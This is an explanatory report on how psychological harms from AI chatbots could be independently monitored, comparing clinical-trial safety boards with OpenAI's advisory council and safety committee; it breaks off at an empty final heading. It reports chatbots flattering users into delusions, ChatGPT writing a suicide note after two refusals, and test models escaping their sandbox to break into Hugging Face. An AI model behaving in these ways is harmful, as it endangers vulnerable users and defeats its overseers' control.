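# Independent monitoring of psychological harms from AI chatbots

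## Psychological harms linked to chatbots and who looks for them now

AI chatbots are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Their makers offer them as general assistants for writing, planning and looking things up, but many people also confide in them. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of a January 2026 expert panel, reports that 13 percent of people under 18 and 22 percent of those over 18 have used a chatbot to get mental health advice.

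Some users have become delusional, suicidal or dependent while using chatbots heavily, and their families, lawyers and doctors have begun to ask who was responsible for noticing. In a clinical trial of a new drug, a committee independent of the manufacturer reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. AI companies have mostly set up advisory councils instead, whose advice they can decline. Whether a committee like the one in a drug trial could work for a product with hundreds of millions of users depends on what the harms are and how they could be detected.

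### What users and families report

The press uses the nickname "AI psychosis" for delusions linked to chatbots. A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients' use of chatbots, notes that "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to them or their families. One of them discussed novel discoveries in mathematics and physics with the chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet.

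A main suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Someone drifting towards a false belief can mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, when the chatbot is only repeating their own view.

Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbot messages in their logs. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a mild case in which the mechanism is easier to see. ChatGPT told a woman that she would meet her soulmate on a particular date, beside a bench overlooking the sea. When she visited the spot beforehand and found no bench, the chatbot moved the meeting to a beach a mile up the road, whereas a friend might have taken the missing bench as a reason to drop the idea.

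Suicidal crises are the most serious of the reported harms. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Her parents had taken her in, and her father had helped her find a therapist, but her parents, therapist and best friend did not know how bad things were. Months later, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found her exchange with ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave the log of nearly 1,800 pages to the US broadcaster NPR. MPR News published NPR's story as *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

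In the log, ChatGPT gave her a good deal of sensible advice, including urging her to seek professional help and giving her the number of the US crisis line. But the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, saw no attempt to explore why Rottenberg would not open up to her therapist. ChatGPT also refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one at the third request. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have let more slip to the people around her, and might be alive. That may be right, but it cannot be tested.

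Dependence and isolation leave less evidence. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among harms that can arise even when no message is overtly unsafe. These harms are also hard to tell apart from the ordinary habits of a lonely person who has started talking to a chatbot.

Chatbots also help some lonely people. In one randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built on generative AI, and their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list (a weak comparison, since a waiting list offers no treatment). Evaluations of Woebot and Wysa, two programs designed for mental health, also suggest benefits for depression and anxiety, according to *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’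 Use of AI*. The National Academy of Medicine panel credited ChatGPT and Gemini with quickly pointing distressed people to reliable resources, but insisted that no chatbot can replace therapy or handle a crisis.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found mental health chatbots relieved symptoms in the short term, but that the trials did not systematically record harms. Those trials also took place under research conditions, whereas the reported harms come largely from general-purpose chatbots that people use alone.

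### How much evidence there is

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, by Diel, Torous and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026), maps what the field has published without pooling the results. They found 3,293 records, including duplicates (the abstract gives 3,137), and kept 119 papers, which they sorted into five categories.

| Category | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
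|---|---|---|
| General conceptual work | 32 | Argument and commentary, no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests of chatbot replies to scripted cases (18 papers) |
| Cognitive overreliance (weaker thinking after handing tasks to a chatbot) | 15 | Correlations and interviews, with 3 experiments |
| AI dependence | 36 | Correlations at a single point in time (19 papers) |
| AI psychosis | 7 | Conceptual papers (6 of the 7) |

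The best-supported harm is poorer performance at mental tasks, which rarely makes the news. Delusions do make headlines, but the only paper with any data on them tested how chatbots respond to simulated users and did not measure effects on real people.

Diel and colleagues could report very little about how often these harms occur. They judge both the occurrence rate and the impact on users unclear for the psychiatric, relational and cognitive harms that the conceptual papers discuss. The few existing figures are hard to use. One study found light to moderate dependence in 76 percent of 1,000 users, but it relied on the researchers' own questionnaire, and the field has not yet validated a clinical measure of dependence on a chatbot companion. John Torous, a psychiatrist and co-author of the review, told the National Academy of Medicine panel that researchers have neither a list of the harms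 nor methods to measure them.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left papers on benefits out of their review, did not grade the quality of the papers they included, and finished searching in November 2025. They warn against concluding from the review that chatbots do more harm than good.

### Adverse events, signals and denominators

In medicine, an adverse event is a harmful occurrence during or after the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. If someone starts taking a hay-fever tablet on Monday and falls off a bicycle on Tuesday, the fall is an adverse event, whether the tablet made them drowsy or the road was wet. The definition deliberately leaves the cause open because people who record only the harms they already blame on a product will miss the ones nobody expected. An adverse event counts as serious if it is fatal or life-threatening, puts the person in hospital,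 or causes lasting disability.

A pharmacist can learn little from one customer's fall. If twelve customers taking the same tablet fall in the same month, the pharmacist has a signal, which is information suggesting that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof. To interpret the signal, the pharmacist needs a denominator, the number of people who took the tablet. Twelve falls among 200 customers would be alarming, but twelve among two million might be fewer than expected without the tablet.

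Danish researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 patients whose illness chatbot use seemed to have made worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. These figures don't give the rate of harm among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot, and the search could catch only cases that staff had written down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. They are a fairly good signal of harm, since they come from clinical notes rather than the news.

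Even a proper rate would not show whether chatbots cause harm. To use invented numbers, if 50 million people in a country use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, about 5,000 users will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Many of their last conversations with it will be distressing to read. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, there would be 5,250 deaths, and no one could identify the extra 250 by studying the logs. Nor could anyone identify the deaths a chatbot prevented. The number of deaths caused or prevented could be estimated only by comparing users with similar people who did not use the chatbot or who used a different version of it.

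Psychological problems can also lead people to use chatbots. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the experimental conditions made no significant difference to the outcome, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Both results fit with troubled people turning to chatbots, but they do not rule out harm to a vulnerable few, which an average over the whole sample can easily hide.

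Individual cases usually have several causes. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors in the deterioration, but not the primary cause.

These distinctions get lost easily. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the entry on the Danish study in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness and even suicides. But the Danish researchers stress that they did not document a direct causal link.

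### Who finds the harms today

Company staff can see far more of the conversations than anyone else. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, though no outsider has verified the figure. But staff can't see what happens to users outside the chat. ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the crisis line's number, and it remains unclear whether she called. A log that stops looks much the same whether the user has died, recovered or moved to another app. Companies also decide what to publish. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert a person of the user's choosing to signs of a suicidal crisis. According to MPR News, when NPR asked how many people had signed up, the company said there was "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

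Journalists report cases that no company would publicise, but they find the newsworthy ones. Chung and colleagues gathered 71 news articles, which described 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 concerned a death by suicide. Only one article drew mainly on police or medical documents, and only 4 of the 71 mentioned any alternative explanation. Such a collection is unlikely to include a user who stopped sleeping for a month and then recovered.

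Lawsuits drive much of the coverage. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy and two on behalf of adults who say that ChatGPT caused them psychosis. It expects the suits, which so far are only allegations, to join a coordinated group of cases in San Francisco. Courts can compel a company to hand over internal documents, which reporters cannot do, but they act only when somebody sues, and Rottenberg's parents chose not to. Courts also rule on whether a company wronged particular people, often years later and about a model that people no longer use.

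Support groups hear from people much sooner. The Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, shared chat logs with Moore and colleagues with the members' consent. But the group misses people who are still delusional, because they have no reason to join a group for people who used to have delusions.

Clinicians may also miss these harms. Rottenberg's therapist did not know about her suicidal thoughts, and patients who mention using a chatbot may not disclose what they told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*.

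Researchers depend on the data that others share with them. The 19 logs came from people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them, so researchers can use them to study what a bad spiral looks like but not to estimate how many users enter one. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations from 18 of those users to several models and scored the new replies. Every model produced fewer delusional, sycophantic and over-intimate replies than the original chatbots had, but all still produced some. Some of the improvement is an artefact of selecting conversations that had gone badly. GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original replies, also did better when it was rerun, with 50 percent of its replies showing delusional behaviour, compared with 86 percent in the original logs.

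More worryingly, when Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages in front of a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. A safety test that starts from a blank chat would miss this increase. However, no users were reading the replies, so the study did not measure their effect on people.

In August 2025 the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author complained in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) that nobody had monitored chatbot harms systematically, and they proposed the regulation of medicines as a model. Systematic monitoring is still missing. Companies hold the conversations and the user counts, families and hospitals know what happened to the users, and no one can combine the two and then require a change to the product. The open questions are who should monitor these harms, with what data,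 and with what power to act on the findings.

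## How safety boards in clinical trials work

A safety board is the independent committee that reviews a clinical trial's results as they come in. It is also called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) or a data monitoring committee (DMC). Its members can find out well before anyone else that a treatment works, or that it is killing people. They advise the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, on whether to continue.

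Boards grew out of the large government trials of the 1960s, in which doctors at many hospitals gave patients either a new treatment or a comparison and tracked who lived longer. Someone had to check the results along the way in case the treatment was doing harm, but the people closest to the data were running the trial and hoped it would succeed. In 1967 a group advising the US National Heart Institute proposed using a committee of outsiders instead, in a paper that became known as the Greenberg report, after the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg. Boards became common in company trials only in the 1990s.

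The main US reference on safety boards is still *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) would replace it, but FDA describes the 2024 text on its website as a draft that is not in effect, and lists the 2006 guidance as final.

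### Setting up a board

Suppose a company wants to test a new diabetes drug on 10,000 people over four years. A computer randomly assigns half of them to take the drug and half to take a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than other people, so the company can expect a few hundred during the trial even if the drug causes none. The company needs someone who can tell whether the drug is causing more.

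The FDA generally recommends a board for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. It also suggests considering one when the participants are vulnerable, such as children or people with diminished mental capacity. Most trials don't need a board, and some, such as a two-week trial of a headache pill, would end before it had anything to review.

The company sponsoring the trial usually chooses the board's members, and three can be enough. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician. FDA also sees value in including someone who has the disease, or a close relative of a patient, as long as that member is not in the trial. The company pays the members, and FDA concedes that boards are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" of the sponsor. FDA recommends that members have no other continuing financial relationship with the company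 and no other role in the trial.

The company and the board agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It sets when the board meets, who may attend, what data the members get and how they handle conflicts of interest. In the 2024 draft, FDA also wants the charter to state which questions the board should answer and which recommendations it can make. If the company or the board could change these rules after seeing the results, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the results had influenced the changes.

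A charter can also be too detailed. In *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative*, Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017) advise keeping charters short and free of legalism, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen in a trial. They drew on a survey of 143 board members and organisers, focus groups and a two-day expert meeting. However, FDA has noticed charters getting longer since 2006.

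The company and the board also agree in advance on stopping boundaries, the statistical thresholds at which the board considers recommending a halt. Each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for an effect, so the thresholds have to allow for repeated looks. The boundaries are guidelines, not binding rules. If a drug crosses the boundary for benefit just as a worrying side effect appears, for example, the board might prefer to wait before recommending a halt.

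### What the board sees

During the trial, the hospitals' data go to statisticians who sort the results by treatment group and prepare a report for the board. Normally only the board and these statisticians see the sorted results, which are called unblinded data.

FDA prefers a statistician from outside the company who has no part in decisions about the trial's design. It notes that an employee who knew the results might reveal them through facial expressions or body language. Calis and colleagues add that a sponsor must not use its contract with the statisticians to restrict what they analyse, and that the board should be able to order extra analyses without alerting the company. If a board suddenly asked for a breakdown of liver failures, for example, the company could guess that the board was worried about liver damage.

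Keeping interim results from the company protects the trial as well as the patients. If the company knew that its drug was working in women but not in men, and then stopped enrolling men, readers of the final results could not tell whether it had a good medical reason or was trying to improve its chances of a favorable result. A company that has not seen the results can change the trial in response to outside news, such as another study's findings, without raising that suspicion.

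Board meetings often begin with an open session, which the company's representatives can attend. It covers practical matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. The representatives then leave, and in a closed session the members and the statistician go through the deaths and other adverse events in each group.

The printed reports may label the groups A and B, in case someone loses a copy. FDA nevertheless recommends that members know which group is taking the drug, because a board should usually demand less proof of harm than of benefit before it recommends stopping. In the diabetes trial, 90 heart attacks on the drug against 60 on the placebo might be enough for the board to recommend stopping. If the numbers were reversed, the board would probably want to wait to see whether the benefit held up.

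A board can learn almost nothing about a drug from a single heart attack in a person with diabetes. Even a list of 150 heart attacks helps little unless it shows which trial group each patient was in, and FDA considers lists without that information rarely useful. But acute liver failure is rare enough that one or two cases can suggest the drug caused them, so a board may want the details of each. Suicides and psychotic episodes among chatbot users are more like the heart attacks, because some would happen without the chatbot.

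Comparing groups also produces false alarms. If a board compares two groups on 100 kinds of adverse event, about five will differ at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance even if everyone took the same pill. Board members have to judge whether a difference makes medical sense and whether it persists as more data arrive. They also need to know how well the drug is working, because a risk that would be unacceptable in a mild painkiller might be worth taking with a drug that prevents deaths.

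### Who decides

After most meetings, the board recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It can also recommend lowering the dose, excluding people at particular risk, warning participants, suspending enrolment until a doubt is resolved, or stopping the trial. Calis and colleagues advise boards to seek consensus and generally discourage voting. They also want the recommendation to go to senior people who can act on it rather than to the team running the trial, which may be too attached to the study.

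The sponsor then decides what to do. FDA describes boards as advisory "in almost all cases" and says it will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make. In the 2024 draft, FDA also leaves the final decision on whether to stop a trial to the sponsor.

FDA regulations require a safety board only for some emergency research, such as a trial of a treatment for people who arrive at hospital unconscious and cannot consent. For other trials, FDA only recommends boards, and sponsors may take another approach if it meets the law's other requirements.

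Other bodies do have the legal power to stop a trial. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, has to approve the research before it starts and can withdraw approval later. The FDA can order a halt, known as a clinical hold. Usually neither has seen the results by treatment group.

| Body | Sees results by treatment group during the trial | Power over the trial |
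|---|---|---|
| Safety board | Yes | Recommends |
| Sponsor | Normally no | Decides whether to continue, change or stop |
| Ethics committee | Normally no | Can withdraw approval at the sites it oversees |
| FDA | Normally no, but can ask for data | Can order a halt |

Sponsors have the formal power to act on a board's recommendation, but they depend on the board's knowledge and find its recommendation hard to dismiss. They have not seen the comparison between trial groups, so they are poorly placed to argue that the board has misread it. They have also agreed to the charter, and usually to the stopping boundaries, so they cannot easily complain about the rules.

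Reporting duties make it harder for a sponsor to hide a bad finding. If a board recommends a change because serious and unexpected adverse events are more common in people taking the drug, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report this to FDA. If it finds a reasonable possibility that the drug is responsible, it must tell FDA and the doctors running the trial, who generally inform their ethics committees. FDA can also request the board's meeting records after the trial. This still leaves a gap, because the sponsor is the first to judge whether the drug is to blame, though it does so knowing that FDA may later read those records.

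A sponsor that ignored a recommendation to stop would also seriously risk its reputation, and probably the drug. If more patients died, it would have to explain its decision to the doctors who had enrolled them, the courts and the officials deciding whether to approve the drug, with the board's written warning on file. This informal pressure works best on a sponsor that will need those people's cooperation later.

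Sponsors sometimes stop a trial without clear advice from the board. In 2004 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, halted a trial of oestrogen in 10,739 women after finding an increase in strokes. The safety board's members had disagreed about whether to stop it.

NIH's rules for the research it funds are stricter than FDA's. Since 1998, NIH has required monitoring of every clinical trial it supports, and a board for multi-site trials that carry potential risks for participants. These rules are conditions of funding, so a researcher who breaks them can lose the money.

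On 2 November 2026 NIH proposed extending its monitoring rules to all the clinical research it supports, and it is taking comments until 6 January 2027. Almost two-thirds of that research is not clinical trials, according to *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, an article from CITI Program, which trains researchers in research ethics. Each study would need an approved monitoring plan that matches its risks. Under the proposal, a university study of how chatbots affect patients would need such a plan if NIH paid for it, but a company releasing a chatbot to the public would not.

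### Three boards at work

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is probably the best argument for having safety boards. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. In the late 1980s, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, tested this assumption by comparing the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

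At first the board chose to see the results only under coded labels, so its members did not know which group was taking the drugs. By April 1989 the gap between the groups was too large to leave unexplained. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, the investigators reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. The institute stopped both drugs in the trial.

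A doctor treating these patients could hardly have noticed the harm. The drugs were visibly doing what they were supposed to do, and sudden death was already a feared risk after a heart attack, so each death seemed to be caused by the patient's heart condition rather than the drug. Without a placebo group, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs for years.

The sponsor of CAST was a public body with nothing to sell. Pfizer had far more to lose with torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. Pfizer had reportedly spent about $800 million developing it. The drug's main trial enrolled 15,067 people, who all took a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important drugs of its generation.

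Two days later the safety board recommended stopping the trial. It had counted 82 deaths among people taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it, a difference that crossed the stopping boundary set in advance. Pfizer stopped the trial the same day and abandoned the drug. When Barter and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, the counts had risen to 93 and 59.

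The board had found 31 extra deaths among 15,000 people at hundreds of clinics while Pfizer's chief executive was publicly praising the drug. Pfizer had no legal duty to follow the board's recommendation. But it could hardly have kept giving people the drug once it knew about the deaths, and it would have had little hope of getting the drug approved.

In 2021, the safety board for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial objected to how the company had reported its results, rather than to any harm from the vaccine. On 22 March the company announced that the vaccine had been 79 percent effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The board had seen more recent data, and that night it told the company and US officials, including those at the NIH institute for infectious diseases, that the announcement might have relied on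 outdated information. The institute published the board's concern within hours.

In its letter, which the press soon obtained, the board put the vaccine's effectiveness at between 69 and 74 percent. Three days after its first announcement, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76 percent. The gap was small, and the vaccine still worked well. The episode matters mainly because the board could warn someone other than the company. The US government was helping to fund and run the trial, so its officials received the warning directly and could make it public. A board that reported only to a company, under a promise of confidentiality, would have found it much harder to correct the record.

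### How a deployed chatbot differs from a trial

Before people enter a clinical trial, doctors screen them, turn away those at special risk, explain the dangers and usually obtain written consent. The doctors then track what happens to each participant. If a new risk appears, the board can recommend excluding more people, or telling current participants and asking for their consent again. Chatbot users start without comparable screening or consent, and the company generally doesn't know which of them have a history of psychosis or which later end up in hospital.

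A deployed chatbot also has no control group by default. When a company gives a new model to everyone at once, no users are left to compare against, as patients on placebo are in a trial. Non-users are a poor substitute because troubled people may be more drawn to chatbots. Someone would have to create a fair comparison, for example by giving the new model to a random selection of users first.

A clinical trial ends, so its safety board can plan around a known number of patients and meetings. Monitoring of a chatbot would continue for as long as people used it. Thresholds designed for a four-year trial would need to be adjusted, because there would be no limit on how many times the board analyzed the data.

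Stopping a chatbot would also affect people differently from stopping a trial, after which patients usually go back to the standard treatment. If a company switched off a popular chatbot, millions of people would lose a tool they use for work, and some lonely people would lose what they regard as a friend. A monitor would therefore need good evidence before recommending a shutdown, and milder options for the many cases in which a shutdown would do more harm than the fault.

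Chatbots also keep changing. In most trials the drug stays the same throughout, but an AI company can change its model, or the instructions it gives the model, in any week. A board that met every six months might spend its meeting reviewing a version that nobody used any more. Trials that finish quickly have a milder form of this problem, and FDA suggests building in pauses so that a board can review one group's results before the next group enrols. An AI company could similarly pause between the stages of a release.

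The hardest difference to fix may be access to data. In a drug trial, the board sees the results and the sponsor does not, which is much of the reason the board's advice carries weight. A chatbot company already has the conversations and usage data, while an outside monitor would start with neither. The company could answer any warning by saying that its own data showed no problem, and the monitor could not check.

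## What advisory councils at AI companies can and cannot do

AI companies already ask outsiders for advice about their users' mental health, often through an advisory council. OpenAI's arrangements are the best known because journalists, a lawsuit and two state attorneys general have made details public. Its council of psychologists and other specialists can only advise. A committee of its directors can hold back a new model, but has no clinicians on it.

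### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, when it already faced a wrongful-death suit from the parents of a California teenager. The council's job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy AI use for people of all ages, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on topics such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," which means that OpenAI, not the council, makes the final decisions.

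OpenAI consulted some of the members informally before it set up the council. When it was designing parental controls, they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. They also influenced the tone of those messages.

A psychologist on an advisory council can improve a draft message to parents before anyone receives it, and the council can object to a dangerous feature while it is still a plan, before it has harmed anyone. A drug trial's safety board can't give this kind of help because it reviews results from people who are already taking the drug.

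A council is much less suited to finding out whether a product already in use is hurting people. When OpenAI announced its council, it said members would meet with its teams, but did not promise them access to conversations, counts of harm or comparisons between users. The listed members include specialists in child development, digital mental health and public health, but OpenAI described none of them as a biostatistician, a standard member of a trial board.

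The council began with eight members. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six, but this is weak evidence of who had left, since the page may have been wrong or out of date. One of the original eight, the Stanford clinician Sara Johansen, did join the company. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) lists her in August as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy.

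There is nothing improper about an adviser taking a job at the company, and Johansen may well have more influence on ChatGPT as an employee. The move would be more awkward for a member of a safety board, because if members can reasonably hope for a job at the company, outsiders will wonder whether they are holding back criticism.

OpenAI also consults clinicians who are not on the council. By August 2026 it was working with more than 260 mental health experts on how ChatGPT recognises distress and directs people to help. Some of them belong to its Global Physician Network, whose members test the chatbot's replies and help shape the company's policies. In September more than 80 licensed experts' work with OpenAI led to the release of a set of test conversations for scoring AI models (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI's partnership with the American Psychological Association, the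 main professional body for US psychologists, is meant to produce guidance for parents, clinicians and school psychologists.

Much of this work is probably useful, but the experts are mostly judging what the chatbot writes. A good reply in a test does not show what happens to people who receive similar replies. OpenAI could consult 2,000 clinicians in this way and still not know whether ChatGPT had put more people in hospital this year than last.

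### The adult mode episode

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would let adults have erotic conversations. The post surprised the company's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI planned to launch the feature, later known as adult mode, in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

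In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans, and the members reportedly objected unanimously, though it isn't clear whether they took a formal vote. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, pointing to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

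OpenAI planned to keep minors out of ChatGPT's adult mode with software that estimates a user's age, but at one point the software was mistaking about 12 percent of minors for adults. About 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI said that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

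In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, but it still intended to release the feature. The *Journal* reported the council's objection later that month. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the feature still had no launch date.

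OpenAI clearly overrode the council in January. It is harder to say whether the council's objection later helped stop the feature, because the project had many other problems. Engineers were struggling to train a model that would write erotica without also producing scenes of incest and bestiality. Some employees doubted that the project had anything to do with the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

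Press accounts differ on whose objections led OpenAI to drop its adult chatbot. The Next Web lists the advisers alongside staff and investors, but suggests the investors' objection may have been decisive. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* attributes the decision to concerns from employees and investors.

The best evidence that the council influenced OpenAI is the company's promise to study emotional attachment, one of the council's two main worries. But employees had also warned about compulsive use and about users neglecting real relationships, so the idea may not have come from the council. My best guess is that the council contributed modestly, mostly after newspapers reported its objection and the company had to defend its plans to people who could hurt it. If nobody had talked to the *Journal*, the public would not have known that the council had objected.

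It is a little unfair to OpenAI to compare it with Pfizer, which promptly abandoned torcetrapib. Pfizer's board could count deaths, whereas OpenAI's council was predicting the effects of adult mode before anyone had used it. Adult mode also raised the question of how far a company should protect adults from their own choices, and Altman answered that it should "treat adult users like adults". Psychologists can say how likely dependence is, but their expertise does not settle how much of that risk adults should be free to take.

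Still, the company could have let a small group of verified adults try the feature, agreed with the council on how much distress or compulsive use would be too much, and shown the council the results. The council could then have argued from evidence, and the company would have found it harder to defend a refusal to listen.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI does have a committee that can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. The board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make safety recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). It gained the authority to delay releases that September, when the company turned it into an oversight committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would also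 receive reports on how models behaved after release, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

The committee's powers became a public commitment when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states and could have objected. In return for not objecting, the California Attorney General (2025) obtained a signed memorandum on how OpenAI would govern itself.

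Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter may attend all the business's board meetings but may not sit on its board. The memorandum gives a California court jurisdiction over disputes, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the Attorney General's consent.

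On paper, the committee has more power than a trial safety board, which can only recommend. It's less certain that the committee can use that power over psychological harm, because the memorandum does not define "safety and security". In the memorandum, OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but the text doesn't assign that task to the committee.

Kolter, at least, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, thinks mental health is part of its job. When asked about the committee's concerns in an Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he named "the impact to people's mental health" as something to address "from a safety standpoint". That is good evidence of how he sees the job, but a new chair might see it differently, so it would be safer to include mental health in the committee's written terms.

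Most of those terms are not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, complained in September that the company had not published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the board resolution defining the committee's authority. The coalition is a critic of the restructuring, so its claims warrant some caution, but OpenAI could answer this one by publishing the documents.

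The committee seems to use its powers. In 2025 Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever delayed a release, citing confidentiality. Kolter later testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more data. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so the delays may have had nothing to do with users' mental health.

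The committee would also need people who can recognise psychological harm in data. Besides Kolter, its members in late 2025 were a technology executive, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and a lawyer. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. None of the members is a psychiatrist or an epidemiologist, though their backgrounds suit a committee concerned with cyberattacks and rogue AI. All of them serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

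Without such staff, the committee depends heavily on what the company notices and passes on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had taken a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and found out only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures that led up to the attack.

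The Hugging Face attack, though unrelated to mental health, suggests that OpenAI may not always know what to report. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, and it went to the police. But a family whose son has stopped sleeping and believes he has discovered a new physics may not connect this with a chatbot for months, and may never tell OpenAI.

### What outside assessors can get

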